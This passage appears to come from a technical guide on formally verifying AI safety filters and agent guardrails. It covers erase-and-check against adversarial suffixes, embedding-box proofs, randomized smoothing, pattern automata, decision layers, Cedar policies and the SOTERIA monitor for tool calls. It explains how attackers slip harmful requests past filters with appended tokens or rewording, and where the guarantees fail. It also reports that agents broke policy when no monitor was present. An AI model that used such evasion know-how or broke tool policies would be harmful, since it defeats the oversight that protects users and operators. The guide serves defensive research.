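| Cube, ±0.005 in each entry | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ±0.05 in each entry | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around altered versions of the sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

ERAN had the most success with proofs for the smallest cubes, but for medical questions these cubes contained just 10 of 11,209 new variants. It could prove almost nothing about the larger cubes, which contained many more.

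Boxes based on language contained at least as many test variants as the larger cubes and were easier to verify. To build one, the researchers altered a sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions and drew a box around them, rotated to fit closely. With Marabou, a complete verifier, the share of boxes proved rose to 11.7% for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. However, the test variants came from the same kinds of edits as the boxes, so the boxes may contain fewer of the rewordings that real users write.

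### A region may contain the wrong sentences

The other danger is that a region contains a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One rephrasing was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a region includes that sentence, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

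Two people checked samples of the altered sentences. Among the robot questions that a language model had rephrased, one person judged that the original label no longer fit 20%, and the other judged that it no longer fit 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because it is unclear which questions require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

In a later experiment with more varied edits, the researchers looked for such errors directly by embedding variants of sentences that the filter should let through and checking whether any fell into a proved region. At most 3 of the 3,400 regions for robot questions contained one, and none of the 989 for medical questions did. This is encouraging, but the search covered only sentences the researchers generated.

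If a safety filter is proved to block every text in a region, any harmless sentence in that region will cause a false alarm. A proof that the filter allows every text in a region also guarantees that any harmful sentence there will get through.

### Training for these proofs

One way developers can make these proofs more likely to succeed is to train the filter on the verifier's bounds, as ART does, which requires no counterexamples. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports that such training makes the bounds for word replacements much tighter.

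The other, adversarial training, does use counterexamples: it searches each region for a vector that the network misclassifies and trains on it. Casadio and colleagues used a gradient-based search inside their boxes. They compared this with simply adding the altered sentences to the training data, and measured the share of boxes that Marabou could prove:

| Training | Proved, robot | Accuracy, robot | Proved, medical | Accuracy, medical |
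|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 93.6% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| Altered sentences added | 11.3% | 94.6% | 38.2% | 93.2% |
| Search for violations in the boxes | 45.1% | 92.4% | 82.2% | 93.5% |

Searching for violating vectors during training greatly increased the number of proofs and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, could prove even more of the medical boxes, 88.4%. But the search can only find violations and cannot prove that none exist, and this training never led to a proof for every region.

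Training on violations can reduce precision much more with other embeddings. The later experiment used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Training on violations raised the share of robot questions that the filter caught from 87.3% to 99.8%. But the share of flagged questions that were about the chatbot's identity fell from 96.7% to 60.2%, so about four in ten flags were false alarms. One likely reason is that the regions for this model were far larger, and training had to assign all of that space to one class, including vectors that no sentence produces.

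Adding altered sentences to the training data did help Chen, Ladner and colleagues. In a separate test, they added three versions of each toxic comment with most words replaced by synonyms, which raised the share of certified comments from 0% to 44% while accuracy stayed at 91%. The two groups used different models and regions, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

### Erase-and-check

Other proofs about text don't look inside the network at all. Attackers can often get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, counter this with a procedure called erase-and-check:

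1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

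The procedure needs d + 1 filter calls. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 calls protect against about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The filter can be any model that always gives the same answer for the same text. For filters whose answers vary randomly, a similar guarantee holds for the probability of detection.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on harmful prompts from a public collection. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. A fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 in its test set. The theorem extends these detection rates to the same prompts with any short suffix added, so the researchers did not need to run an attack to establish them. Without erase-and-check, a gradient-based attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero with 12 added tokens.

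The guarantee applies to tokens rather than the characters users type. If a request ends in "bomb" and the attacker adds "s", the tokenizer may turn "bombs" into a single token, and erasing tokens would then not recover the original request. Developers could avoid this by erasing characters instead, but that would require more filter calls.

Attackers can also put tokens in the middle of a request. If they add one block of up to d tokens, erase-and-check has to try erasing every possible block, which takes roughly n × d calls for a prompt of n tokens. If the added tokens can be anywhere, it has to try every possible set of up to d tokens, which takes 6,476 calls for a prompt of 14 tokens and d = 6. In the experiments, this took an average of 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT at d = 6. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticizes erase-and-check for its exponential running time, but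 this criticism applies only to scattered tokens, not to suffixes.

### False alarms from shortened prompts

Every extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, checking 21 versions would produce a false alarm for 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on similar texts usually coincide, so the real rate can be much lower. At d = 20, erase-and-check wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training data included shortened harmless prompts, which probably helped.

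ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, and most were easy to recognize as harmless, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. "How do I kill a Python process?" would be a harder test, because the filter has to classify "How do I kill a" once the procedure has erased the end of the question.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "tell me how to make a bomb. Do not answer this", which a person might reasonably consider harmless. If the filter flags the first sentence, erase-and-check must block the two together, as long as the second has at most d tokens. A larger d therefore protects against longer attacks but also blocks more requests that later words make harmless.

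### Voting on random copies

Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common verdict. A small change by an attacker affects only some of the copies, so it cannot reverse a large enough majority.

Suppose a message has ten words and each copy keeps only one of them. If nine copies count as harmful and one as harmless, the margin is 80 percentage points. Changing one word can switch one vote, which reduces the margin by 20 points. Three changes leave a margin of at least 20 points, so the verdict is safe against any three replacements. In general, if each copy keeps k of N words, and an attacker changes r of them, the verdict is safe when

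p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from N. The fraction is the share of copies that contain none of the changed words.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) states a weaker condition, with 1 − 2 · C(N − r, k) / C(N, k) on the right-hand side. This condition certifies some verdicts that an attacker could overturn. With ten words, one word per copy and a vote of six to four, it would certify the verdict against five changed words, but an attacker could use those changes to switch five of the six majority votes and win nine to one.

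Long messages have too many copies to check them all, so developers estimate the vote from a sample, which gives the guarantee a small chance of being wrong. Casadio and colleagues list methods that used between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples. Smoothing can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, reduced accuracy from 96% to 82% while adding some robustness to word replacements. The paper's own method certified 90.6% of reviews in one collection and 76.5% in another.

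Smoothing can also add random noise to vectors. For noise with standard deviation σ, *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With votes of 90% and 10%, the radius is 1.28σ. If the vectors are embeddings, this is again a distance between vectors, with the same uncertain relation to meaning. The paper argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

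Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one of its shortened versions is flagged, which gives a stronger guarantee against suffixes than requiring a majority to be flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority rule could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. They can use the stricter rule because attackers want harmful requests to look harmless and have little reason to attempt the reverse.

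Several later defenses give up the proof or change what it covers. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), relies on the fragility of adversarial suffixes. With two of its three kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. This is an experimental result about one kind of attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) criticizes defenses that report only such results and proposes a smoothing method with a guarantee.

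### Why these guarantees remain local

A proof about word replacements covers only variants of a chosen text. If each word is one token and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants of one comment make up only about one in 3.5 × 10⁷⁴ of all 20-token texts. The boxes that Casadio and colleagues drew around medical questions filled about 10⁻²⁰ percent of the space that their training sentences spanned. Like any test-set figure, the share of comments that receive certificates does not prove anything about comments outside the test set.

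Erase-and-check comes closer to a global property, because its theorem holds for every prompt and every short suffix. But the theorem guarantees only that if the filter flags a prompt as harmful, erase-and-check will also flag that prompt with a short suffix added. Developers still have to test whether the filter flags harmful prompts, and the theorem offers no protection against those it misses.

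Developers can make some of these properties global by changing the system. If a program replaces every word in a fixed group of synonyms with the same standard word before the filter runs, swapping words within the group can never change a verdict, but the filter can no longer distinguish those words. If erase-and-check tests every beginning of a prompt, however short, adding text to the end of a blocked prompt can never unblock it, but the system also blocks a whole news article if its opening words alone trigger the filter.

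## What does verifying only a text classifier's last layer show?

A verifier that follows a text through a transformer gets looser bounds with every layer. Kezins and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying only the last layer of their three guardrails, which converts a single vector for the whole text into a score. Because harm has no formal definition, they draw regions around the vectors of 10,000 known harmful prompts and check whether the last layer would block every point inside. The check is exact and very fast, and it found violations in all three guardrails. However, running the guardrails on the same prompts also reveals violations, and the check cannot show which text, if any, produces the violating point it finds.

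### One corner decides the whole box

The last layer computes

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the text's vector, w contains the weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks the text if the score is above a threshold τ. Suppose the region is a box, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each entry xᵢ. To prove that the guardrail blocks every point in the box, it is enough to show that the lowest score in the box is above τ.

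The sigmoid rises with its input, so the score is lowest where the weighted sum z = w·x + b is lowest. Each entry adds its own term wᵢxᵢ to this sum, and inside a box each entry can vary without affecting the others. The sum is therefore lowest when every term is. A term with a positive weight is lowest at lᵢ, and a term with a negative weight at uᵢ, which gives

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the guardrail blocks every point in the box. If not, the corner that produced z_min is a counterexample.

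Suppose the weights are (2, −1), b = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If the first entry lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, the worst corner is (1, 1). The sum there is 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the property holds. If the second entry can go up to 3, the worst corner is (1, 3), where the sum is 2 − 3 = −1 and the score is about 0.27, so the proof fails.

This interval arithmetic was too loose for the links filter, but it is exact here because each entry appears only once in the sum. The last layer also has no units that switch on or off, so the verifier has no cases to split. Training and verifying all three guardrails took about four hours of GPU time.

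### Drawing regions around known harm

Kezins and colleagues trained their guardrails, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a public safety dataset. They took the 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a separate dataset of machine-generated hate speech. For each prompt, they recorded the vector at the token that summarizes the text, which is the first token in BERT and the last in GPT-2 and Llama.

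As in the example with "kill" and "hurt", a box with upright sides can have a corner that scores much lower than any real text's vector inside it. The researchers therefore rotate each box to fit the data, using a method adapted from *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool that creates verification problems from text. They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.

They tried a single box around all the harmful vectors, and then separate boxes around clusters of similar ones. To see how well these regions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, they built them from 9,900 of the harmful prompts and tested them on the other 100 and on 100 harmless prompts. Recall is the share of new harmful prompts that fell inside a region.

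| Guardrail | Regions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | one box | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-2 | boxes around clusters | about 61% | about 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | one box | 23% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | boxes around clusters | up to 28% | about 64% |

For BERT, the cluster boxes had a precision near 100%, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than its single box.

GPT-2's precision of 56% is a serious problem for any proof. Kezins and colleagues describe precision as the share of harmless prompts that stay outside the region, which would mean that 44 of the 100 harmless prompts fell inside. Precision usually means the share of prompts inside the region that are harmful, and by that definition about 65 harmless prompts would have fallen inside. Either way, a guardrail that blocked everything in the region would block at least 44 harmless prompts, so a successful proof would also guarantee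 those false alarms.

The researchers suggest that Llama's recall is low because the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. The length of its vectors may explain much of the gap between its recall and GPT-2's. A new prompt falls outside the box if even one entry of its vector is higher or lower than in all 9,900 earlier prompts. For a single entry, the chance is about 2 in 9,901 if the new prompt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the entries varied independently, a new prompt would fall inside the box 86% of the time with vectors of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, but only 44% of the time with vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2's recall is close to its estimate, but Llama's is well below, so Llama's representations may also be more spread out.

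A shape tighter than the box would probably contain even fewer new prompts. The convex hull of the known examples, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, always fits inside the box. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside this hull.

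### Was a violation certain from the start?

For the final check, the researchers rebuilt the regions from all 10,000 prompts and gave each guardrail two thresholds. One balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The other is the lowest score of any of the 100 harmful test prompts, so it catches them all. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

Every configuration returned SAT at both thresholds, so each contained a violation. The paper reports one result per guardrail for the clusters rather than one per box, so some of the smaller boxes may have passed.

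At least for the single boxes, this result was certain before any verification. When Kezins and colleagues ran the guardrails on the prompts they had used to build the regions, some of those prompts received very low scores:

| Guardrail | Balanced threshold | Lower threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
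| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

A box around all the harmful vectors also contains the vectors of these missed prompts, so it must contain a point that scores below the threshold. Developers have to run the transformer on every prompt to draw the box, and computing the scores at the same time would reveal the violations and their texts. The result for the clusters was less predictable, because the clustering method can leave isolated points unclustered, and those might include the missed prompts.

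The researchers see the low scores as support for their method, arguing that the SAT results reflect real misclassifications and not just oversized boxes. One of their examples is a prompt that lists insulting claims about women. The guardrails do miss harmful prompts, but the researchers found these misses by ordinary testing, which doesn't show that the corner the verifier identified is also a real failure. A more informative experiment would remove the missed prompts, rebuild the boxes and rerun the check.

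Even then, the proof would probably fail for a large box, however good the guardrail. Suppose 768 entries contribute equally to the sum and vary independently, each following a bell curve. Among 10,000 prompts, the lowest contribution from any one entry would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations below its average. The lowest total would also be about 3.9 of its own standard deviations below average, because high and low contributions largely cancel out within a real prompt. The worst corner combines the lowest contributions of all 768 entries, so its total is more than 100 standard deviations below average. Real entries don't contribute equally, so the gap would be smaller, but the proof can fail even if no prompt comes anywhere near that corner.

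Casadio and colleagues had already run into this difficulty with vectors of only 30 numbers. They drew one box around all the questions that a filter should catch and shrank it to exclude known exceptions. The verifier ERAN could not prove the property for this box, either for questions about whether a chatbot is human or for medical questions. When they instead grouped the questions into 50 to 250 clusters, with a box around each, ERAN proved the property for at most about 4% of the boxes. Training on violations inside the largest boxes hardly helped.

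The worst corner may also be a vector that the transformer cannot produce. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that virtually all widely used language models rescale their final vector to a nearly fixed length. The possible vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere, or of an ellipsoid if the model also stretches each entry by a different amount, and most points in a box are not on that surface.

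Suppose three harmful prompts have the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), all of length 5. With the weights (2, 1), their weighted sums are 10, 11 and 10. An upright box around them has its worst corner at (3, 0), where the sum is 6. If the guardrail blocks sums above 8, the verifier returns SAT. But that corner has length 3, and every vector of length 5 inside the box has a sum of at least 10, so the guardrail would block every vector in the box that the transformer can produce.

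### Probabilities instead of a yes or no

Kezins and colleagues also tried a less demanding test. They fitted one or more multidimensional bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture model, to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of this modelled harm the guardrail would block. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is itself normally distributed. For one bell curve with average vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together, the probability of blocking is

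P = Φ((w·μ + b − ln(τ / (1 − τ))) / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With several bell curves, the result is the average of their probabilities, weighted by the share of the harm that each one represents.

For the weights (2, −1), suppose the average vector is (1.5, 0.5) and the entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The weighted sum then has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2² × 0.5² + 1² × 1² = 2. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of 0, so the guardrail blocks Φ(2.5 / √2), or about 96%, of the modelled harm.

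The table compares these probabilities with the guardrails' results on the 200 test prompts. The counts of harmless prompts follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Guardrail | Threshold | Modelled harm blocked | Harmful test prompts blocked | Harmless test prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
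| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Lowering BERT's threshold raised its certified share from 55% to 100%, but also raised false alarms from 6 to 59. Even with a certified share of 100%, the guardrail lets through at least one of the 10,000 known harmful prompts, which scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13.

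The certificates also do not reliably estimate how much real harm a guardrail catches. BERT and Llama blocked a much larger share of the harmful test prompts than of the modelled harm, while GPT-2 at its higher threshold blocked a slightly smaller share. The calculation is exact for the fitted bell curves, but real vectors may not follow them, and the 100 test prompts may differ from the rest. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts each guardrail blocks would be simpler and would not depend on a fitted curve.

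Llama's figure also assumes that the 4,096 entries vary independently within each bell curve, because the researchers had too few prompts to estimate how the entries vary together. In the example with two entries, assuming independence gives 96%. The true probability would be almost 100% if the entries had a correlation of 0.9, and about 90% if the correlation were −0.9. Llama's true figure under the model could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.

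### Counterexamples without a text

A counterexample from this method is a vector, or list of numbers, but developers need a text to judge whether the guardrail made a mistake. Kezins and colleagues say that converting the vector back into text is fundamentally impossible because it compresses the whole prompt.

That claim is too strong for the vectors of real prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama. They prove that after ordinary training from a random start, two different prompts almost surely have different vectors at the last token. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six models. In principle, then, the last token's vector alone identifies the prompt, although the proof assumes exact arithmetic and heavy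 rounding could make two vectors equal.

No efficient method is known for recovering a prompt from the verifier's counterexample, which is a single vector. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vector at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces a match, then moves to the second position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, but they also had one vector for each token.

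The bigger obstacle is that probably no text produces the violating corner. A model with a limited context window can read only finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many vectors, while a box contains infinitely many points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a fixed vector to a model's internal states to change its behavior almost surely moves those states to points that no prompt produces. Their theorem does not cover the corners of boxes, but a corner that combines extreme entries from many different prompts is very unlikely to match any one text's vector exactly.

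A real text could still have a vector close to the corner. If it were close enough and the corner's score were clearly below the threshold, the guardrail would let the text through. Developers would have to search for such a text and ask someone to judge whether it is harmful, because a text whose vector lies inside a box around harmful prompts isn't necessarily harmful.

### Why these counterexamples cannot drive repair

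The algebra of repair is manageable. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to reduce repair over a region with flat sides to repair at a finite set of points, which for a single linear layer are the region's corners. In the example where the worst corner has a sum of −1, raising b from 0 to slightly more than 1 makes the guardrail provably block the whole box.

But this repair raises the sum for every text and has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to just under 0.27. Proving the property for BERT's single box this way would require a threshold below 0.070, and BERT already blocked 59 of the 100 harmless prompts at 0.13. GPT-2 would need a threshold below 0.002, and it already blocked 83 of the same prompts at 0.15.

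Changing the weights might reduce false alarms, but it cannot prevent them for harmless prompts whose vectors lie inside the box, because the last layer would have to block the whole box and still allow some points in it. The same conflict arises when harmful and harmless texts have identical features. Developers can resolve it only by changing the regions or the vectors.

Retraining the transformer could move harmless prompts out of the region, but it would move the harmful ones too. Developers would then have to draw new boxes, and a counterexample from an earlier round might fall outside them all. In the spam classifiers, the feature map stayed fixed during repair, so a stored counterexample still described the same kind of account in the next round. Developers of a text filter can get the same stability by freezing the transformer and training only a small network after it, as Casadio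 and colleagues did, but then repair cannot correct mistakes in the vectors.

Even a successful repair would protect only against texts whose vectors fall inside the proved region. For Llama, a single box contained the vectors of 23 of the 100 new harmful prompts, and an attacker could try to reword any of those 23 to move its vector outside. Developers would have to run the transformer on a text to find out whether the proof covers it, and they could then get the verdict from the last layer without any proof. Kezins and colleagues also point out that their regions provide no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the original prompts, such as help with building weapons or encouragement of self-harm.

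## Which parts of a text filter can be proved, and which must be tested?

The last layer of a guardrail is easy to verify, but its inputs are numbers with no clear meaning. Other parts of a text filter are also easy to verify, and people can understand their inputs. A filter might first clean up the text, for example by converting it to lower case. It then searches for banned patterns and runs several learned detectors, each of which scores the text for one kind of harm. A decision layer combines the matches and scores into a verdict.

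| Part | What a verifier can prove for every input | What developers have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | which patterns can remain in the text | whether the changes preserve the meaning |
| Pattern rules | which texts match | how many matching texts are harmful |
| Learned detectors | little beyond the range of the scores | how often the scores are right |
| Decision layer | how the verdict depends on matches and scores | how accurate the verdicts are |

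### Pattern rules as finite automata

A pattern rule blocks a text that contains a certain string or matches a more general pattern, such as any address in a given domain. Most such rules correspond to a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For the string "spam", the automaton needs five states, numbered 0 to 4 by how many letters of the string it has just matched. After "sp", an "a" moves it from state 2 to state 3, an "s" moves it back to state 1, and any other character returns it to state 0. Once it reaches state 4, it stays there and the filter blocks the text.

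A verifier has to examine only the five states, however long the text is. Suppose a developer replaces this rule with one that matches "spam" only as a whole word, and wants to know whether the new rule still blocks everything the old one did. The verifier runs both automata side by side and lists every pair of states they can reach together. If a text can end in a pair where the old rule has matched and the new one hasn't, that text, such as "spammer", is a counterexample. If there were no such pair, this would prove that the new rule blocks everything the old one did, for texts of every length.

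Checking many rules together can still be impractical, because twenty rules with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states. Developers can often check the rules separately instead. Some pattern languages also let a rule refer back to text it has already matched, which finite automata cannot do in general.

### Clean-up steps

Many clean-up steps are finite transducers, which are automata that also output text. Suppose a step reads from left to right and replaces each pair of spaces with a single space, so that a rule for "free money" also matches when two spaces separate the words. If there are three spaces, the step replaces the first two with one and copies the third, which leaves two, so the rule doesn't match. A verifier would find this error by searching for any input whose output contains two spaces in a row.

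A better step records whether the last character it wrote was a space and, if so, skips any further spaces. It needs only two states, and checking both proves that its output never contains two spaces in a row.

A verifier can also analyze the clean-up step and the rule together. If the clean-up step is a finite transducer and the rule is based on a finite automaton, another finite automaton recognizes exactly the raw texts that match the rule after clean-up. Developers can therefore prove that the filter blocks "free money" with any number of spaces between the words.

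Solvers for such problems exist. *String Constraints with Concatenation and Transducers Solved Efficiently* (Holík, Janků and colleagues, 2020) presents one for conditions that combine transducers with string concatenation. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2025) formalizes a kind of transducer in which one transition can cover a whole class of characters, which is useful because Unicode defines more than 150,000.

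### A decision layer with three detectors

The decision layer receives a short, fixed-length list of numbers, however long the text is. It is therefore a feature-vector classifier, so the solvers that verify spam classifiers can verify it too.

Suppose three detectors score a message between 0 and 1 for threats (t), scams (s) and hate speech (h). A fourth input, b, is 1 if the message matches a list of banned addresses and 0 otherwise. Training has produced the decision score

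D = t + s + h − 2·ReLU(t + s − 1) + 0.5b

and the filter blocks messages for which D is at least 0.8. The negative term could come from police warnings about extortion in the training data, which are harmless but score high for both threats and scams.

The first property we want is that raising any detector's score never unblocks a message. The verifier finds a message that violates it, with t = 0.9, s = 0.1, and h and b at 0. The message's decision score is 1, so the filter blocks it. If s rises to 1, the decision score falls to 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1 and the filter lets the message through.

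To repair this pair, we replace the weight −2 with w and require that D not fall:

1.9 + 0.9w ≥ 1, so w ≥ −1

With w = −1, raising t or s increases D until their sum reaches 1 and then leaves it unchanged. Raising h always increases D. The property therefore holds for every combination of scores.

The second property is that the filter always blocks a message that matches the banned list. D never falls when a detector's score rises, so its lowest value for such a message occurs when all three detectors give 0, and the verifier has to check only this case. Here D is only 0.5, so the filter would let through a message with a banned address. Raising the weight of b from 0.5 to 1 makes the property provable, with a margin of 0.2 for rounding errors.

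This second proof holds for any detector scores between 0 and 1, so it holds even when the detectors are wrong. Together with a proof about the clean-up step and the pattern rule, it guarantees that the filter blocks every text that contains a banned address after clean-up. The proof doesn't have to analyze a transformer, which matters because no algorithm can decide the same kind of requirement for every transformer.

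Neither property guarantees that the detectors score texts correctly. If a real threat gets scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, its decision score is 0.6 and the filter lets it through. The first property also compares scores rather than texts, so a detector could still give a lower score to a more threatening version of a message. The repaired filter also blocks the police warnings that it used to allow.

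### Decision layers in use

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic has a decision layer simple enough to verify by hand:

z = 0.55p + 0.45c

The score p comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states of the protected language model. The score c comes from a separate language model trained as a classifier. Both weights are positive, so raising either score never lowers z.

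To save computation, the system calculates c only if p exceeds a threshold. Assuming it allows all conversations at or below that threshold, raising p still cannot unblock a conversation, because it can only trigger the second classifier or raise the combined score. But the second classifier can block only the conversations it receives. In December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of production traffic to the second classifier, so for the rest the result depended on the probe alone.

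Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers write the decision layer as explicit rules. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026), rules for the AgentCore service can now use the results of AWS's content detectors. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (2026), Jinno tested a rule that blocks prompts with a violence score above 0.2. This rule is monotone in the score. It blocked an English threat every time but a Japanese one only three times out of four, probably because the detector's score varied around 0.2 between attempts.

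A decision layer also has to handle missing scores. When Jinno applied one rule to two AI services, AgentCore could not evaluate the rule for one of them and blocked every request to that service, including harmless ones. A proof about scores between 0 and 1 doesn't cover missing scores unless developers include them in the proof's domain.

### Forms and tool calls

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty of judging text by accepting only structured inputs, such as a refund form with an amount, an order date and a reason chosen from a menu. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, produce similar data because each tool call names a tool and fills in its arguments. A policy such as "no refunds above $500" has an exact meaning for these inputs, so a solver can check it. Free-text fields, such as the body of an email, still require judging text.

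Cedar is a language for such policies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues designed it so that a program can translate any set of rules into a formula that a solver can always decide (*Cedar*, 2024). In their tests, translating and solving a question about a policy took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. AWS uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls in AgentCore, a feature that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

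AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a mistake that a solver can catch. A rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. A developer then adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This weakens the exception, though the change may look stricter. A request for a discount on 73 limited-edition items is a counterexample, because the new rule allows it and the old one did not. The analysis reports the new policy as "more permissive".

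AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes how AWS used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar's translation of policies into formulas is sound and complete. This guarantees that if the analysis finds two policies equivalent, they give the same answer to every possible request, and if it finds a difference, they answer at least one request differently.

The proof covers the values in a request but does not show that they are true. In AWS's discount example, a policy can take the customer's status from a login token that the language model cannot change, but the model fills in the number of items. The policy can require that number to be at least 50, but it cannot verify that the customer ordered that many.

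### Policies about sequences of calls

Some policies depend on earlier calls. For example, an airline's agent might have to check that a customer has not yet flown before cancelling a reservation. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that plain Cedar cannot express conditions on earlier events or on detector scores. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can express both, but InfoQ (2026) reports that policies with conditions on earlier events cannot be formally analyzed as Cedar policies can.

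*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) proves compliance with such policies by making the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan lists the possible steps and the conditions for moving between them. Dafny, a solver-based verifier, then checks whether every path through the plan obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown. The agent then corrects the plan and resubmits it, with up to eight retries. This is another loop of verification and repair, but it repairs a plan instead of a model's parameters.

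An agent can depart from a proved plan, so SOTERIA includes a monitor that checks each call against the policy and blocks violations. The complete system committed no violations on 207 tasks with four language models. Without the monitor, agents that had gone through planning and verification still committed 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash on 50 airline tasks. The plan is still useful because it can include required later steps, such as reading a file back after changing it, which a monitor that only blocks calls cannot make an agent perform.

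The figure of zero violations depends on the formal policy, because the formulas the monitor enforces also define what counts as a violation. He and colleagues used 24 to 41 formulas for each of three sets of tasks. The researchers checked a language model's drafts of these formulas by hand, but still had to correct some and add others when they audited the results. The guarantee also holds only if the tools behave as described.

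A system can obey the policy and still fail to complete the task. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88% of the airline tasks but only 18.6% of longer tasks with files and documents. Without safeguards, the same model completed 30.2% of the longer tasks, but it violated the policy in more than half of those cases.

### Translating a written policy

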